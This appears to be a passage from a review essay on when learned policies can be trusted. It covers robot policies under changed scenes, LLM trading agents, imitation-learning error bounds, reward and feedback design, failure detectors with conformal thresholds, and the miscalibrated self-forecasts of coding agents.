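The ABot-M0 figures come from *RoboSeed* (2026), in which Ma, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded on 8,027 of the 10,030 altered tasks, or 80.03 percent, compared with 96.75 percent on the original ones. The model's developers had reported a similar 80.5 percent in *ABot-M0* (2026). They had pretrained it on more than six million trajectories from over 20 kinds of robot and added a network that extracts three-dimensional shape from images. They also used an image generator to show the policy the scene from two additional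 viewpoints, which scored 14 points higher than one additional viewpoint on the tasks with a moved camera. Ma and colleagues kept the shape network but replaced the network that interprets images and text, and the total hardly changed, so the original one was probably not decisive. ABot-M0 differs from π0 in too many other ways to tell how much each contributed.

*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a smaller model that produces a chunk of 30 movements in about 93 milliseconds, with no search and no predicted images. The model was pretrained on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, some video of human hands, and 24 million still images. For each still image, software places a virtual robot in the scene, chooses a starting pose and camera position at random, and calculates the movement that would carry out an instruction. The training data therefore constantly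 varied starting pose and camera position, the two changes that had ruined π0's performance.

The still images alone probably don't explain the improvement. On RoboTwin, a different benchmark, Liang and colleagues found that pretraining as a whole raised success in randomised scenes by 35 points, while in a smaller experiment the still images contributed 2.5 points. Not every new policy has improved this much, either. *Leap-VLA* (2026), published in the same month as *CogACT2*, reports 69.2 percent on LIBERO-Plus, ranging from 80.4 percent at the easiest level to 53.3 percent at the hardest.

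CogACT2 also retains the weakness that Fei and colleagues found. On LIBERO-PRO it succeeded in 98.9 percent of tasks when the instruction was paraphrased and 87.7 percent when objects had a different colour or size, but only 32.7 percent when objects moved to new places and 33.5 percent when the task itself changed. These scores are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, since the two papers give very different results for π0.5 on changed tasks. The table's 90.2 percent for object layout is much higher than the 32.7 percent here, probably because LIBERO-Plus includes tasks that only add clutter and keeps a moved target in the same relation to its neighbours.

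*StellaVLA* (2026) shows a similar limit. Giving the policy a worked demonstration to follow improved success by 23.5 points over a comparable model when the camera moved, but by only 0.1 points when the layout changed. In the new layout, the spatial relations in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

On a real robot, CogACT2 picked up and placed objects in 93.3 percent of trials when its training had included the objects and tablecloths, though not in those arrangements, and in 60.0 percent when it had not. Broader training now covers many situations that were once unfamiliar, and reactive policies can handle changes they could not handle a year earlier. Most still fail when the goal is new or the scene is rearranged.

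### When the cues are weak

Financial markets are much less regular than LIBERO, because share prices already reflect most public information. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six language models as traders by replaying three periods of the US stock market: a rally in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. After every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large companies and replied with its orders.

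Wang measured skill by "alpha", the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned from the overall market and from common investing styles. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random company from the same sector. The agents' average rank was 54 on a scale where chance gives 50.

Wang tested the cues separately, because poor results could mean that the agents were bad at using good cues. The five models that traded regularly all preferred companies with positive news, but the correlation between the news score and the shares' performance over the next five days was only 0.004. No other feature in the agents' instructions reliably predicted returns. When Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with another company's, the agents did about as well as before. These results are better evidence of low validity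 than the agents' failure alone, although they cover only large American companies, whose prices adjust to news fastest.

A simple rule that follows price trends earned more than every agent in 2026 and 2020, much as formulas outperformed the clinicians Meehl studied. But Wang reports only the rule's return, not its alpha, so the rule may have gained from a rising market.

The study also gives an example of a cue that works in testing but fails in use. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good headlines and bets against it after bad ones. The rule gained 0.32 percent per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. But many of those headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news that had not yet been published. With the correct publication times, it lost about 0.07 percent per trade.

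Wang's agents did little deliberating, since each decision was a single call to a language model without tools or a separate planner, though a model may reason in text within one call. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) tested agents that reasoned in writing before acting and had tools and a memory. They ran 21 language models for 50 days on live American share prices and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Models that ranked highly for general ability did not trade better. Yu and colleagues think some models made good use of live news, but they did not run the same models without reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether deliberation helped.

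Other live tests look more favourable. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that language-model agents can trade profitably and often beat buying and holding. But the results varied widely. One agent lost 38.7 percent on Tesla shares with one language model and gained 21.9 percent with another. A profit over a single period is also weak evidence of skill, since Wang found that two runs of the same model differing only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

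Deliberation is of little use here in any case, because comparing the consequences of two purchases helps only if something the agent observes predicts which will do better.

The same agents were much more dependable when the task had a clear right answer. Wang added a rule telling one model to hold 30 percent of its money in cash whenever its indicators showed an uncertain or nervous market. Its stock allocation fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. Someone could reasonably trust that agent to follow a cash rule without trusting it to choose stocks.

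## What kind of feedback does a policy need?

Kahneman and Klein's second condition for reliable intuition is long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Behaviour cloning seems to meet this condition only in situations the expert reached, where each recorded observation comes with the action the expert took. A policy also makes mistakes of its own, and demonstrations rarely show how to recover from them.

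### How small errors compound

Suppose a robot arm moves a cup using a policy cloned from an expert's demonstrations. Each episode has H movements, and in situations the expert would reach, the policy chooses a wrong movement with probability ε. One wrong movement may leave the cup tilted in the gripper. If no demonstration contains a tilted cup, the policy may go wrong at every later step.

In this worst case, a first mistake at step t ruins that step and all later ones, which makes H − t + 1 bad steps. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), so the expected number of bad steps is

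Σ (H − t + 1) ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) ≤ H²ε

where the sum runs from t = 1 to H. The bound holds because each of the H terms is at most Hε. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved it rigorously in 2010, and Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give this shorter argument. If a mistake had no effect on later observations, the expected number of bad steps would be only Hε.

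| Error rate ε | Steps H | Chance of no mistake | Bad steps if mistakes have no after-effects | Bad steps if the first mistake ruins the rest | Bound H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 82% | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

A policy that matches the expert 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in only 37 percent of episodes. At that error rate, the bound allows for loss on every step of the episode, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is more useful at the lower error rate, where the table shows the loss almost quadrupling when the task length doubles, in line with the bound.

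Many real mistakes are harmless, so these figures are a worst case.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

An obvious remedy is to show the policy what to do in the situations it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

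1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a network learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The resulting policy performs the task while a computer records every situation it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developers add the labels to the existing data and train the network again on all of it.
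5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the policy that does best in validation.

To see why this helps, imagine that the policy controls the arm for part of an episode and the expert then takes over. Handing over one step later makes a difference only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Adding up the H possible delays gives

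extra loss ≤ uHε

With ε at 1 percent and H at 100, the extra loss is at most u. If the expert can always recover from a wrong movement in three steps, the policy loses about three steps per episode instead of 37. But if a wrong movement smashes the cup, u can be as large as H and the bound is H²ε again, so expert labels help only where recovery is possible.

The two error rates also measure different things. The policy now has to choose well in unusual situations as well as ordinary ones. This may be harder to learn, so its ε may be higher than it was on the original demonstrations.

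Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with simple linear policies in two video games. In a racing game, a person steered a kart around a track from which it could fall into space. The cloned policy kept falling off no matter how many laps the person recorded, because the laps were nearly identical. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy no longer fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck against one. DAgger policies also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those situations, and the policies learned to get free.

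### When cloning is enough for a long task

Ten years later, Rajaraman and colleagues showed that no method can avoid a loss that grows quadratically with episode length H in every task. With |S| possible situations and N demonstrations, any learner will lose at least about |S|H²/N on some task, even if it can query the expert throughout N episodes of its own. In a situation that never came up, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead, and in the worst tasks it cannot recover from a wrong guess.

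Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate, so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case. But Rajaraman and colleagues found a method that does better if the learner knows how actions change the situation. Its loss grows as H^(3/2), which is ten times smaller for 100 steps, ignoring constants. An accurate world model can therefore help an agent learn to imitate even if the agent never uses it to plan.

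Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which cloning needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one. They studied cloning with the usual −log P penalty on the expert's actions. With n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

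R is the largest total reward possible in an episode, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. H does not appear in the formula. Suppose the only reward is 1 for putting a cup on the shelf, there are a million candidate policies, and δ is 5 percent. Then 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 10 movements or 10,000. A real network can represent far more than a million policies, so the figure is only an illustration.

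The proof relies on the fact that the policy and the expert pass through the same situations in an episode until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point in the episode is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. The policy loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement and at most R in any other. Training with this penalty keeps the chance of a disagreement low.

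The guarantee holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the network uses the same parameters at every step. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with H. R also grows with H if every step can earn a reward. When both grow, the loss is again quadratic in H, as Rajaraman and colleagues found.

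In experiments by Foster and colleagues, longer episodes did not increase the loss for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. The loss did grow with length in a third task, where a network had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Longer strings need a more complicated expert policy, so the number of candidate policies has to grow too.

Under these conditions, questioning the expert during training brings no general advantage. Foster and colleagues still expect it to help in particular cases, such as when the expert's first move is hard to copy but a wrong first move is easy to correct. The comparison also depends on how developers measure the expert's labelling effort. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each labelled situation instead of whole episodes, and proves that a version of DAgger then beats cloning when mistakes are easy to correct.

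Unreliable experts make recordings much less useful. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, with a noisy expert, the error of any method that learns only from recordings can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The paper recommends on-policy distillation, in which the expert gives feedback on the learner's own attempts.

### Why robot arms are harder

The theory also breaks down for robots, because their movements can have any length. If the expert moves the hand 50 mm and the policy moves it 49.8 mm, the difference counts as an error. The policy then errs at every step, which makes the bounds above useless.

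Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied systems in which the effect of a small push dies away with or without the expert in control. Even for these systems, they constructed tasks in which the loss over H steps is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error in copying the expert, up to a limit. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result covers any policy that responds smoothly to the current situation alone and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every situation.

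Deviations grow because of how the policy reacts to them. Suppose that, without any reaction, a deviation shrinks to 90 percent of its size at each step. A policy that mistakenly adds back 15 percent makes it grow by 5 percent per step instead, so a deviation of 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps. Demonstrations that contain almost no deviations can't reveal this mistake. In the proof, two systems produce demonstrations too similar to tell apart, but the reactions that steady one system destabilise the other.

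This is also a worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous movements, and its loss didn't grow with episode length. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the system is unstable by itself, there are tasks where no method that learns from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error.

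Rounding each movement to one of a fixed set doesn't remove the problem. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that with rounding, the loss must in general grow at least in proportion to H, partly because data is limited and partly because of the rounding itself. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can also grow exponentially.

### Action chunks and disturbed demonstrations

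Many robot policies carry out a whole chunk of movements before they use a new camera image. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation of why this limits compounding error: the policy makes fewer decisions per episode, so it has fewer chances to go wrong.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation. During a chunk, the policy can't react to its own deviations, so it can't amplify them, and a stable system has time to shrink them. In the example above, eight steps without reacting would reduce a deviation to 43 percent of its size. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, the loss is at most a constant multiple of the copying error, however long the task.

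In a simulated task that involved hanging up a tool, a robot arm succeeded much more often when it carried out longer chunks of movements. Predicting a long chunk but using only its first movement did not have the same effect. The arm was stable because a fast low-level controller pulled its hand towards each commanded position. A simulated running animal had no such controller, and chunks ruined its performance. Even a stable arm can't respond to a slipping cup until the current chunk ends.

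*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) questions whether chunking itself is essential. In the paper's setting, error over H steps can grow as 2^H without chunks but only as (k + 1)^(H/k) with chunks of k movements. Over 20 steps, that is a factor of about a million without chunks and 121 with chunks of ten. A policy that decides at every step but uses an earlier observation gets the same reduction, so the benefit seems to come from not responding to the latest deviation.

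For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues have a computer add random disturbances to the expert's movements in half of the demonstrations. The recordings contain the movements the expert intended, so the data shows how to recover from each disturbance. If the system is smooth and the expert can keep it stable, the loss grows at most in proportion to H.

In simulations, randomly nudging the expert's movements while recording the intended ones worked about as well as DAgger, although the expert never saw the policy's own attempts. Recording the disturbed movements instead made the method fail badly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random nudges may be a bad idea for delicate work.

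The results differ mainly because their assumptions do:

| Result | Main assumptions | How the loss can grow with length H |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, 2010 | Cloning, with a fixed error rate on the expert's situations | H² |
| Ross and colleagues | Expert labels the policy's own situations, and mistakes are cheap to correct | H |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Separate rule for each step, and mistakes may be irrecoverable | H², even with expert labels |
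| Foster and colleagues | Consistent expert that the network can represent, shared parameters, fixed total reward | Not at all |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous movements, stable but unknown system, simple policy | Exponentially, up to a limit |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunks | Continuous movements, system stable without feedback | Not at all |
| Zhang and colleagues, disturbances | Continuous movements, smooth system that the expert can stabilise | H |

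Someone who wants to trust a cloned policy with a long task should therefore ask whether its mistakes are recoverable and whether its training data includes examples of recovery. More demonstrations without mistakes may add little, as happened with the kart.

### Delayed reward

An expert's label applies to one action, but a reward for finishing a task usually comes only at the end and doesn't show which actions led to it.

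Suppose an arm can grip a cup in two ways. The firm grip holds 95 percent of the time and the loose grip 85 percent. Nine more stages must then succeed for the cup to reach the shelf, and each does so 90 percent of the time with either grip. If a sensor reports at once whether the grip held, about 140 attempts with each grip are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the only feedback is whether the cup reached the shelf, the success rates to compare are 37 and 33 percent. Because the later stages shrink the difference, the same test then takes about 2,400 attempts with each grip, roughly 17 times as many.

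One remedy is to learn an estimate of how well the task is going. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, did this for a robot policy of the same name at the company Physical Intelligence. People label each finished attempt only as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these attempts to predict, at any moment, how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. The system then scores a stretch of movement by its "advantage":

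advantage = predicted steps before − predicted steps after − steps taken

If the predicted number of steps remaining falls from 60 to 40 over ten steps, the advantage is +10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of expectations. If a cup slips and the prediction instead rises to 70 over those ten steps, the advantage is −20. The slip gets a negative score even if the robot recovers and the attempt succeeds. This makes delayed feedback more specific, but the scores are only as accurate as the second network's predictions.

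### Misleading feedback

Fast feedback can still mislead if the agent's own actions determine what it observes, as they did for the physician who spread typhoid. An agent can get stuck this way through bad luck alone. Suppose a robot arm succeeds 60 percent of the time with grip A and 80 percent with grip B. It tries each grip once and then always uses the one with the better success rate. There is a 12 percent chance that A succeeds and B fails on those first tries. B's success rate is then zero and A's can never fall that low, so the arm never tries B again, and its feedback, though accurate, is only about A.

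The usual way to explore is to keep trying actions that look worse, which is risky when an attempt can break something. Amin and colleagues describe their system's exploration as largely greedy. It relies on randomness in the policy and on people stepping in to show it something new. They consider this reasonable because the policy already acts sensibly after learning from demonstrations.

A policy's behaviour can also make its training data repetitive. In early rounds of the Mario experiment, Mario was often stuck in one place, which produced many nearly identical situations to label. Ross and colleagues had the expert take control part of the time, which freed Mario and led to more varied situations. This raised the average distance per stage slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 out of about 4,250.

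The reward may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a camera checks whether a cup is on the shelf but can't detect cracks. A careful motion gets the cup there 90 percent of the time and never cracks it. A fast motion gets it there 97 percent of the time but cracks one cup in ten, so only 87 percent arrive intact. Training on the camera's signal favours the fast motion, and more practice reinforces it. Quicker feedback wouldn't help either, because someone has to inspect the cups to find the cracks.

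Demonstrations avoid some of the difficulty of defining a reward, because a person who values intact cups will handle them carefully. But behavior cloning copies a careless person's handling just as faithfully.

### Robots that improve with corrections and practice

The reactive policy π∗0.6 combines several kinds of feedback. It names the next part of the task in words and then outputs a chunk of movements. The network that predicts the remaining steps is used only during training.

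The policy first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of each task. The robot then practised, sometimes alone and sometimes with a human operator who watched and took over by remote control when it went wrong. Learning from these interventions is a variant of DAgger in which the expert corrects some mistakes instead of labelling every situation.

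Amin and colleagues then trained the policy on all the data, including the bad attempts. Each action came with a text label that marked it as good if its advantage was above a threshold and bad otherwise. Operators' corrections always got the good label. When the robot is in use, its input includes the good label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

On folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice and corrections more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. They also cut the failure rate roughly in half. The final success rate was above 90 percent on every main task except varied laundry. Three smaller experiments give more detail about the feedback involved:

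| Task | Feedback in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Success above 90% after the first round; 50% more successes per hour after the second |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour, after an initial drop; about 90% success at folding and labelling |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

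The two clothing experiments show that a robot can improve from its own experience with no further expert help except success labels. How much corrections help is less clear, because the box experiment combined them with practice. Amin and colleagues think corrections are best for large mistakes. Taking over interrupts the robot, operators vary in quality, and a correction can't easily teach subtle things such as working faster. The theory behind DAgger also assumes perfect labels, but the operators' corrections are imperfect.

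The collar experiment also shows how much a policy's learning depends on what people count as success. The robot started from a position in which the earlier policy often folded the shirt with its collar facing down. When the raters counted that as a failure, practice almost eliminated it. If they had ignored the collar, the reward would not have discouraged the mistake.

Amin and colleagues applied two standard reinforcement learning methods to the same T-shirt data, and neither improved much on the model that had learned from demonstrations. More experience wasn't enough by itself, because how a system turns feedback into better actions also matters.

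The improved policy made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs don't give a failure rate for changed scenes, and the measured success rates come from tasks the robot had practised. People also had to judge every attempt and reset the scene. A success rate of about 90 percent may be good enough for boxes, where most failures came from running out of time, but a robot could not safely learn by trial and error to carry hot tea past a child.

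## Can a policy tell when it is beyond its competence?

A robot that cannot safely learn from spilling hot tea could instead stop and call a person before it fails, but it needs some sign that failure is likely. Human experts are better at noticing an unusual case than at judging their own hunches. Kahneman and Klein explain that an unusual case breaks a familiar pattern in the outside world, whereas people rarely know where their hunches come from.

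Engineers face the same two problems with a trained policy. They need to detect unfamiliar inputs and to give each action a confidence that matches how often such actions succeed. Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't solve the second problem, because a robot may handle an unfamiliar cup easily and drop a familiar one. Engineers have an advantage over psychologists because they can record a policy's internal activity over many runs and compare it with the outcomes.

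### The cost of not asking

Suppose that asking a person costs 1, a failure costs 50, and the person always gets the task right. If the agent fails with probability p, acting alone costs 50p on average. It should therefore act alone only when

50p < 1, or p < 2%

An agent that reports a 1 percent risk when the true risk is 30 percent will act alone, with an expected loss of 15. The opposite mistake leads to a much smaller loss, because an agent that reports 30 percent when the true risk is 1 percent will ask, losing 1 instead of the expected 0.5 from acting alone.

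Good calibration is not enough to make these decisions well. Suppose 90 of 100 tasks carry a 1 percent risk and the other 10 carry a 30 percent risk. An agent that reports the average, 3.9 percent, for every task is perfectly calibrated, but it always asks, which costs 100. An agent that can distinguish the two kinds of task asks only about the risky ones, for an expected cost of 55.

Researchers measure this second ability with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect ranking gives 100 percent.

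### Where a warning can come from

The policy's output probabilities provide the warning that takes the least computation. Some policies build each movement from a series of tokens and assign a probability p to each one. A detector can average −log p over the tokens and treat a high value as a sign that the policy may fail. But a policy may spread its probability across several good ways to grip a cup, so that each has a low probability. It may also assign high probabilities to a bad movement, for example if it has learned where the soup usually is and reaches there whatever the instruction.

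Another method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, show them all the same image, and measure how much their chosen movements differ. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests that a situation is unfamiliar. Running several large networks takes a lot of computation, so robot researchers often sample several actions from one policy instead, or check whether each new action chunk agrees with the previous one.

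A detector can also measure distance from past experience. While a policy runs, its network computes arrays of numbers, called features, that summarise the situation. The detector stores the features from earlier runs and compares each new set, e, with them:

score = d(e, successful runs) − d(e, failed runs)

Here d is a distance, such as the average distance to the nearest stored examples. If engineers have no failed runs, they use only the first term.

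Finally, engineers can train a small network to predict failure from the same features. *SAFE* (2025) introduced such a predictor for robot policies that handle many tasks. Unlike a simple distance, a trained predictor can learn to ignore differences that don't matter, such as the colour of a tablecloth. The predictor adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

*SAFE* compares these methods in simulation on tasks that the detectors had not seen, although the policies had trained on some of them:

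| Source of the warning | Average AUROC on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 54–62% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 62–71% |
| Conflict between successive action chunks | 65–74% |
| Distance from past runs, including learned versions | 58–74% |
| Trained failure predictor | 77–78% |

Some methods work only with certain policies, so the rows don't all cover the same tests, and small differences between them mean little. Even the trained predictors rank a success as riskier than a failure more than a fifth of the time. *ActProbe* (2026) suggests this happens because a policy's features mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour. Its detector uses only the movements the policy outputs, so it also works when a company keeps the network's internals secret.

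### Choosing a threshold

A risk score needs a threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to set one from past runs. In its simplest form, an engineer collects N successful runs, notes the highest risk score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and α at 5 percent, q is the 95th score. For a new successful run,

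P(highest score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

If the new run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector raises an alarm only if the score is in the top five. This argument holds however the detector computes the score. Detectors for robots usually use a threshold that changes during the run, because the normal level of the score changes too.

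The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it while flagging only about 5 percent of failures.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution and new lighting raises them all by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises from 5 to 26 percent. A rise of two standard deviations takes it to 64 percent. If a change lowers the scores of failing runs, the detector will miss more of them. The threshold is therefore least dependable in the unfamiliar situations where a warning would be most useful.

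### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a question. Their system, KnowNo, deals with instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
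2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

To set q, the researchers labelled the correct option in 400 example scenarios. The score for each scenario was 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. When q is chosen from these scores as above, the remaining options include the correct one at least as often as the user requires. For tasks with several steps, the score was based on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

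In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. With a target of 75 percent, the robot succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials, compared with 38 percent without help. But it asked for help in 58 percent of steps and 92 percent of trials.

A poor model can meet the target by asking for help more often, so meeting it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. In a kitchen test with a target of 85 percent, the researchers replaced the original model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters. The system still chose correct plans 87 percent of the time, but it asked for help in 86 percent of cases, up from 67 percent with the original model.

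The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, the text describes the objects accurately, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. It therefore covers errors in choosing a step, such as selecting the wrong bowl, but not errors in carrying it out, such as dropping the bowl.

### Detecting failure in changed surroundings

Detecting failures of movement requires monitoring the robot as it works. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful runs. Their most consistent version trains a network to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. An unfamiliar observation produces an unusually large output, and the size of the output is the risk score.

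The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The best version in each test averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best version after each test. Many alarms coincided with a visible mistake, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

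The researchers also changed the surroundings. In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 cm during the run, and thresholds set on familiar runs still worked well. On real robots, they replaced the white and grey towels from training with a green one, or crumpled a towel and put a blue spatula beside it. Most detectors did worse there with the old thresholds, and some flagged nearly every run, because even successful runs were often slow or jerky, which raised their scores.

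Recalculating the thresholds from successful runs in the changed setting helped. But someone who wants to know whether a robot is safe in a new kitchen won't have successful runs from that kitchen.

To prepare the detector for such changes, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to both the training data for SAFE's failure predictor and the runs that set its threshold. This improved detection in simulation and on real robots. For π0 on a real robot, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54.

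However, a detector that labeled every run a failure would have scored 0.73 in the same test, because more than half the runs failed. For π0-FAST, a related policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, and labeling every run a failure scored 0.77. These scores are averages over many thresholds, including poor ones, so a detector with a well-chosen threshold might do better. They still give little reason to rely on such a detector in surroundings its designers did not anticipate.

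### Late alarms and false alarms

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that many alarms come at the wrong time because of how researchers label the training data. SAFE's predictor learns from one label per run, so every moment of a failed run counts as failure, including the part before anything went wrong. *FailureSpot* instead marks the moment when the robot first strays from its task.

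Marking every run frame by frame takes a lot of work, so their detector first learns from rough signs in the policy's movements, such as conflicting action chunks, near-stillness or sudden large motions. People then label only the runs the detector is least certain about. The researchers report better timing and overall accuracy with three robot policies.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) looked for warnings that people can interpret. They separated a policy's internal activity into simpler parts and named parts for what they seemed to track, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it still fitted in new runs. If the "closing next" part is active while the "near the bowl" part is not, the policy is probably about to close the gripper too early.

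For π0.5 in simulation, their detector caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 percent of successful runs. Half of its alarms came within ten steps of the failure's start. A detector that used all the internal activity without names caught 95 percent, with 6 percent false alarms and a median delay of 25 steps. The tests varied the starting positions of objects but used the same tasks the detector was trained on.

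The results on a real robot were much less clear. The main detectors' AUROC was too uncertain to rule out guessing, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to operators stopping failed attempts after about two seconds. When the robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best detector caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 94 percent. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure with the second cup but none with the first.

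Whether ten steps is fast enough depends on the failure. At 20 steps per second, ten steps take half a second. This leaves time to retry a missed grasp, but a cup dropped from 80 cm hits the floor in 0.4 seconds.

The penalties from the start of this section show how much timing matters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs would fail, an alarm carries a penalty of 1 because a person has to step in, and a failure carries a penalty of 50. The table compares a detector that correctly classifies about 76 percent of successes and 76 percent of failures with one that has the rates Ahmed and colleagues found in simulation.

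| Detector | False alarms | Total cost if every alarm is in time | Total cost if half the correct alarms are too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, robot always acts alone | 0 | 2,500 | – |
| None, robot always asks | – | 1,000 | – |
| Right about 76% of both | 228 | 866 | 1,816 |
| Catches 99%, with 3% false alarms | 28.5 | 103 | 1,341 |

If its alarms come in time, the weaker detector is slightly better than always asking, even though six in seven of its alarms are false. If half the correct alarms come too late, always asking is better than using either detector.

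### Language agents forecast their own success

A language agent can state how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such forecasts on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another, which could read files but not run the tests, estimated the chance that the code was correct. It gave estimates before, during and after the work. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its final estimate.

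| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

The forecasts of success were much too high and barely distinguished good code from bad. If a bad piece of code cost twice as much as a review, GPT-5.2-Codex should skip the review only when the risk of failure is below 50 percent. It reported an average risk of 27 percent, so it would often skip the review, even though 65 percent of its attempts failed.

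All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work began, when they could read the existing code but had not seen the proposed solution. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer less critical, which resembles people's tendency to feel confident when the evidence fits together.

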